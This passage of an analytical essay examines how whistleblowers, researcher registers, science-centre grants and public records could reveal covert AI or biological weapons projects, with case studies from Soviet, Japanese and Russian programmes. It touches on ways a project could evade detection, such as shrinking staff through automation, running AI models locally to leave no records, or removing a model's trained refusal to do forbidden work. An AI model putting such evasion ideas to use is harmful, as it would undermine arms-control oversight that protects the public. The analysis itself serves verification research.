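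The proposals differ on how private the interviews should be. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That could protect researchers from bullying by foreign officials, but few people would report their own government's secret project with one of its officials in the room. The RAND researchers' arrangement is better for finding violations because the employee can speak to inspectors in private. To protect company secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on which questions inspectors could ask.

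Scher and the RAND researchers also differ on lie detectors. Scher suggests funding research to improve them, while accepting that scientists have not shown current polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff. The RAND researchers recommend against developing better ones because governments could abuse them. A weak test would also flag mostly innocent people, because so few of those screened would be guilty.

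Scher also proposes sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a covert project and catch researchers who accept. Researchers would then have reason to suspect that genuine offers were traps, which could make secret hiring harder. But someone who accepts a fake offer may never have taken part in a covert project.

### Rewards, protection and the right to inspect

Existing American law offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme lets people report anonymously and protects them from retaliation, but it covers breaches of securities law, so an employee who reported a secret AI model would not automatically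 qualify. A government project might also never pay a fine on which to base a reward.

Paying for information could also attract false claims, as the hope of asylum may have done in Curveball's case. The RAND researchers suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation. This would discourage people from making up claims, but a truthful witness could go unpaid if the government moved the evidence before inspectors arrived.

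The draft treaty offers broader protection, covering employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives at risk because of a disclosure. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent them from reporting violations, and countries would have to offer them asylum and safe travel. The treaty also forbids retaliation through dismissal, threats, imprisonment or restrictions on movement. But a government that already required travel permits could still stop a family from travelling and give some other reason.

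Even a credible whistleblower's report might not lead to an inspection. Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Unless the rules excluded the accused country from the decision, either of them could block an inspection on its own territory. Once the council agreed, the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives countries a stronger right, to demand a surprise inspection that the accused country can't refuse, but according to Scher no country has ever used it.

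National intelligence agencies could keep investigating without the accused government's help. The RAND researchers suggest that smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. But smaller countries would struggle to check the accusations, and either power might keep quiet about a violation to protect a source. Scher and Thiergart say human sources could also help reveal how capable a secret system is. Outsiders cannot test a model that its owners use only internally.

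### The danger to researchers

A system for finding forbidden research could also help a government control its scientists. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate work. Some of his proposals would be intrusive. Companies might have to install monitoring software on work computers, and some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. An official who wanted to silence a critic could use the system's records to see whom that critic had met.

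Whistleblower programmes are less intrusive than constant monitoring because people choose to come forward, and interviews can be kept narrow in scope. A permanent register of researchers' jobs and movements is harder to justify on the evidence so far, particularly if it covers tens of thousands of people to find a few hundred. The analyst in the example would learn more by starting with groups that broke up without explanation and asking only about their members.

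Foreign intelligence services could also use a register to choose people to recruit or kill, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025. AI researchers who feared being killed might hide where they work, which would make the personnel signals less reliable.

Whistleblowers also face punishment from their own governments. Israel sentenced Mordechai Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and Iran executed Amiri. A treaty can promise asylum, but that helps only people who can reach another country or an inspector. These protections would probably work best where employees could already speak fairly freely, and less well where a covert project would be easiest to hide. The RAND researchers note that AI companies have also suppressed whistleblowers, so employees in freer countries would also need some protection from their employers.

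### When a project needs fewer researchers

All these methods depend on a secret project needing many people, but AI is beginning to do more of the research. In June 2026 Scher wrote that leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, though humans remained important. He expected AI's share of the work to grow substantially within several years. By the time an agreement came into force, AI systems might be doing much or all of the research. He argues that once they are capable enough, a project will need computing power but no human experts.

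If automation cut the 300 people to 30, the project's chance of exposure within five years would fall from 51–60% to 7–9%. Within two years, it would be 3% or 4%. Thirty extra departures among 20,000 researchers would be too few to notice in the yearly total, even if the usual rate never changed. Co-authors who left together might still stand out, but a project that small could choose people from different groups or use staff who already worked together in secret.

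Automation could also increase the number of innocent departures. If companies needed fewer researchers, many would change careers or stop publishing, and analysts would have to rule out more people while looking for fewer recruits. Copies of an AI model leave no record of job changes or conference attendance for analysts to follow, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers.

Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, because this would raise fewer legal and moral objections. The RAND researchers also raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training or build a model without it, but it would need people to do this, and they might talk. Inspectors also could not monitor models running on chips they did not know about.

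The RAND researchers expect some human staff to remain even if AI can do all the engineering. Managers would still decide what the project was for, and people would build and maintain its data centres. These workers might know less about the research than Pasechnik or Vanunu did about theirs, but they could reveal where the computers were. Some ways of hiding a data centre would also require specialists. A government that put one underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that had built one before, and that company's employees could also reveal the project.

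## Could following biologists reveal a covert weapons project?

A secret AI project eventually needs thousands of scarce chips, but a biological weapons project can use equipment that vaccine makers and universities routinely buy. Evidence from people therefore matters more in biology, which also has far more people to watch. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) explain that biological research is harder to verify than other fields under arms control, partly because it is spread across the whole civilian economy.

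A state's capacity (its laboratories, staff and money) is distinct from its capability (what its people know how to do) and its intent. Counting biologists mostly measures capacity. Fort Detrick, where the United States once developed germ weapons, has grown greatly since then, and Stiefel and colleagues describe its present work as peaceful. An analyst who watched only its staff numbers could have mistaken that growth for a revived weapons programme.

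### How many biologists there are to watch

No one seems to have published a count of the people who could help make a biological weapon. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, across all fields. If one in ten has relevant training, which is only a guess, that makes nearly 900,000 people, not counting technicians and production staff. The Soviet programme, the largest known, had about 9,000 scientists with knowledge useful for weapons.

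Suppose software like that used on nuclear papers flagged 60% of the scientists who join a secret project and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. The table compares biology with the earlier example of 20,000 AI researchers.

| People followed | Working on the project | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 AI researchers | 300 | 180 | About 200 |
| 900,000 biologists | 300 | 180 | About 9,000 |
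| 900,000 biologists | 10 | 6 | About 9,000 |

Nearly half of the flagged AI researchers would belong to the project, compared with one in 50 of the flagged biologists. If the biological project had only ten members, the share would fall to one in 1,500. Most of the other flagged biologists would have moved to a drug company, changed subject or started work on defences against disease.

Analysts can shorten the list by following only biologists in one country, or only the staff of institutes they already suspect. Governments tried something like this after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they had a good idea of where the weapons scientists worked.

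### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

The Congressional Research Service counts about fifty research and production centres that had worked wholly or partly on the Soviet germ weapons programme. Their funding ran out in the 1990s, and thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or had too little work. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad.

In November 1992 the European Union, the United States, Japan and other partners agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in 1994 and paid former nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister organisation in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, did similar work.

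In a presentation, *Kazakhstan* (Angelieva, 2025), the ISTC's director put its totals at 85,000 scientists, more than 4,700 projects and about $1.5 billion, or roughly $18,000 per scientist over three decades. An undated ISTC fact sheet gives more than 80,000 people and $1.6 billion. Both sets of totals cover every field and include later work in about 100 countries, so they do not show how many biological weapons scientists the centre reached.

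The grants also gave foreign governments a legitimate reason to know who the scientists were and what they were working on. Stiefel and colleagues add that cooperation between American and Russian laboratories let American scientists see for themselves how former weapons institutes were changing.

This arrangement lasted only as long as Russia wanted it. The Moscow Times reported in April 2011 that the Kremlin was pulling out, after the United States and other foreign donors had spent $1 billion on the laboratories. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* linked the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. The centre's announcement, *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center*, reported that the remaining members initialled an agreement in June 2015 to move the headquarters to Astana. The American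 government has since left the Kyiv centre as well. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 7 January 2026, when he also withdrew from 65 other international organisations.

Even at their height, the centres could not follow every transfer of weapons knowledge. The National Academies warned that the ISTC could not stop determined espionage by itself, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage without emigrating. A scientist could pass on information during a trip abroad or over the internet. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem increasingly involved foreigners who came to former Soviet institutions to learn. In July 1998, Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national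 security grounds. The students' teachers had stayed in Russia, so a register of Russian scientists who had moved to Iran would not have included them.

### A survey of 602 Russian scientists

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. If the 602 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

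The answers measure willingness, and most of the roughly 120 respondents probably never received an offer. If the same proportion had held among the 9,000 Soviet scientists with useful knowledge of germ weapons, 1,800 would have been open to the idea. A security service could not have followed that many people closely, and some who meant to go would presumably have denied it to an interviewer.

The survey also compared sources of funding. An earlier conference version, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Western assistance significantly reduced the likelihood that scientists would consider such work, while Russian grants did not. This suggests that neither money alone nor the tendency of grants to go to the most successful scientists explains the effect, since both would apply to Russian grants too. The finding is plausible, but scientists who already felt friendly towards the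 West may have been more likely to seek Western money, so a survey of this kind cannot prove that the grants changed anyone's mind. Another reason for caution is that Ball worked at an American weapons laboratory and the US Department of Energy, which ran some of the assistance programmes, sponsored the research.

### Aum Shinrikyo's recruits

The science centres dealt with people whom a state had already trained to make weapons, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, recruited its own people to make them. On 20 March 1995 the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, though other counts of the injured are lower.

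*Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) describes Aum as having about 10,000 members in Japan and three times as many in Russia, assets of more than $1 billion, and offices in Bonn, New York, Moscow and Sri Lanka. Only a small group worked on weapons. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Hideo Murai, who ran the sect's science, had studied astrophysics.

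A co-author network would have been little help in finding them, because they were young, had published little and came from different fields. Joining a religion, as thousands of other Japanese had, was an obvious explanation for their departure from ordinary careers.

The signs that did point to Aum came from its crimes and its chemicals. In 1989 a lawyer preparing a case against the sect disappeared with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, but the police first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was gravely injured. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported that investigators had found traces linked to sarin in soil near the sect's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji.

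Historians and journalists usually give several reasons why the police did not act sooner. Aum was a legally registered religious body, and officers were wary of appearing to persecute a faith. The evidence was scattered among separate prefectural forces. Japan also had no law against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack. By March 1995 the police were preparing to act, and the Tokyo force had received military chemical protection gear the week before the attack. The police had enough evidence to suspect Aum before then, so a better way of spotting recruits might not have made them act earlier.

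Aum's biological programme failed, although it had the same money and leaders as the chemical one. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues examined why in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), with help from key insiders. Their research included interviews with members on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the work. He concluded that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo's training had been with viruses rather than bacteria.

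In this case, a small group was therefore able to carry out a chemical attack but not a biological one. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, the people worth watching are those who have it, and there are far fewer of them than people with biology degrees. But a list of publications seldom shows that skill, and an experienced laboratory technician may have more of it than a professor.

### What governments declare

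Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention can voluntarily report each year on their laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026) found that only 60 of the 189 members had done so every year since 2020. Another 76 had reported in some of those years, and 35 had not reported at all since the system began in 1987.

SIPRI attributes most of the gaps in reporting to a lack of staff and continuity, so a missing report is weak evidence of a secret programme. Reporting every year is also weak evidence of innocence. Russia is one of only nine countries that Stiefel and colleagues list as having reported every year since 1987, and the Soviet Union was running its secret programme when those reports began.

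Nobody has the job of checking the declarations in depth. The convention's support unit has four employees and an annual budget of about $2.1 million, while the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention is more than 100 times larger. Private researchers and journalists have done much of the public checking, with Russia's military institutes among their main subjects.

### Watching Russia's military institutes

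The Russian defence ministry's 48th Central Research Institute has branches in Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg, all dating from the Soviet programme. Foreign inspectors have never visited them. Milton Leitenberg, the historian of that programme, now regrets that Western officials in the 1990s chose instead to visit the civilian laboratories that Pasechnik had described in detail. In April 2024 the US State Department said that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this and says the institute works on defence.

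The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprint of a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty investigation, shows how much public evidence a secret site can leave. A building contractor had posted pictures of the new complex at Sergiev Posad and called it a "business center". Purchasing records showed that the institute spent more on laboratory equipment in the last three months of 2021 than in the previous five years combined.

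The reporters also found patents and papers by staff at Sergiev Posad and Kirov on how pathogens spread through the air. A molecular biologist in the United States and an anonymous Russian virologist could see no civilian use for some of this work, so the papers are more informative than the Iranian ones on neutrons, which any reactor physicist might have written. They still do not prove that there is a weapons project, because a military laboratory may study how an attack would spread to protect soldiers. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, said that the American accusation rested on large amounts of secret intelligence.

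In 2026 the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published *Ужасы нашего городка* ("Horrors of our little town"), based on public and leaked documents. The group counted at least 102 researchers at the Yekaterinburg branch, the site of the 1979 anthrax leak. It learned about the branch commander's career from a book marking the centenary of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops.

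An otherwise impossible search becomes manageable when there are only 102 people to trace. An analyst could look up each person's former university, co-authors and patents, and notice if several of them moved to the same civilian laboratory. This only works if the analyst starts from a known site. An analyst could not have found the Yekaterinburg branch this way if it had been new and had never had an accident.

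Job advertisements were less revealing. In January 2026 a chemical institute at Shikhany, which had helped to develop the Novichok nerve agents, was looking for dozens of employees, including a chief engineer, accountants, machinists, guards and cleaners. It offered extra pay for handling hazardous substances. The advertisements show that the institute, once close to shutting down, is growing again, but they don't show what it makes. In the 1990s the public learned about the Novichok programme from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the same organisation.

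A neighbouring military institute mostly published research on protective equipment, conventional weapons and testing for poisons. The Dossier Center relied on internal documents for its strongest claims about secret work there and in Yekaterinburg. A separate comparison of Russian institutes found that publications had fallen steeply at one of them, which could mean classified work or only a loss of funding.

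Purchasing records can show links between organisations as well as spending. OpenFacto, a French group that investigates with public sources, used the state purchasing database to link the 48th Institute to a secretive unit of the Russian security service. The database is now much less useful because Russia classified military purchasing data from 2022. Officials can close a public source once they see what outsiders learn from it, as with the Chinese talent lists.

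### Using AI to search public records

In September 2025 President Trump promised the United Nations "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system cannot replace the inspection rules that members have never agreed on, but could help them compare the information they already share. SIPRI suggests a more modest use, helping governments find inconsistencies in their own reports before they send them.

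Stiefel and colleagues propose training software to recognise normal biological research in publications, trade records and satellite images, so that it can flag departures from the pattern. They say the method needs testing first. Testing will be difficult because so few weapons programmes have been confirmed, the same problem that limits the nuclear software. Biologists also often have good reasons to do unusual research. In early 2020, thousands of scientists suddenly switched to studying a dangerous virus, and a system trained on earlier years would have flagged them.

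### Whether AI replaces the experts

AI could make following people less useful if it lets a project do without trained biologists. The evidence so far differs between computer work and laboratory work.

By early 2025, AI was ahead of most specialists on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

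Results from a real laboratory were different. Between June and August 2025, Roberts-Gaal, Righetti and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of basic laboratory tasks, randomly assigning each to a group that could use AI or one that had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

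The result fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill. But it is more than a year old, and AI models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems can probably give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed. Vogel mentions in *AI and bio threat assessments* that automated laboratories, which carry out experiments ordered remotely, could be another way around the need for skill.

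A trained biologist may gain more from AI than a novice, because the biologist already has the practical skill and can use AI to learn what they need from neighbouring fields. A state might then need ten specialists where it once needed a hundred. If those ten disclosed the secret at the same rate as people close to it in the Soviet programme and at Los Alamos, the project would have only about a 3% chance of exposure in five years.

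Stiefel and colleagues point out that using AI can also leave evidence. Companies that offer AI over the internet keep records of what their customers ask, and companies that make DNA to order know what a laboratory has bought. These records would be more specific than a scientist's list of publications, but they contain commercial secrets and companies do not normally share them. A careful group could avoid leaving AI records by running a model on its own computers. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source.
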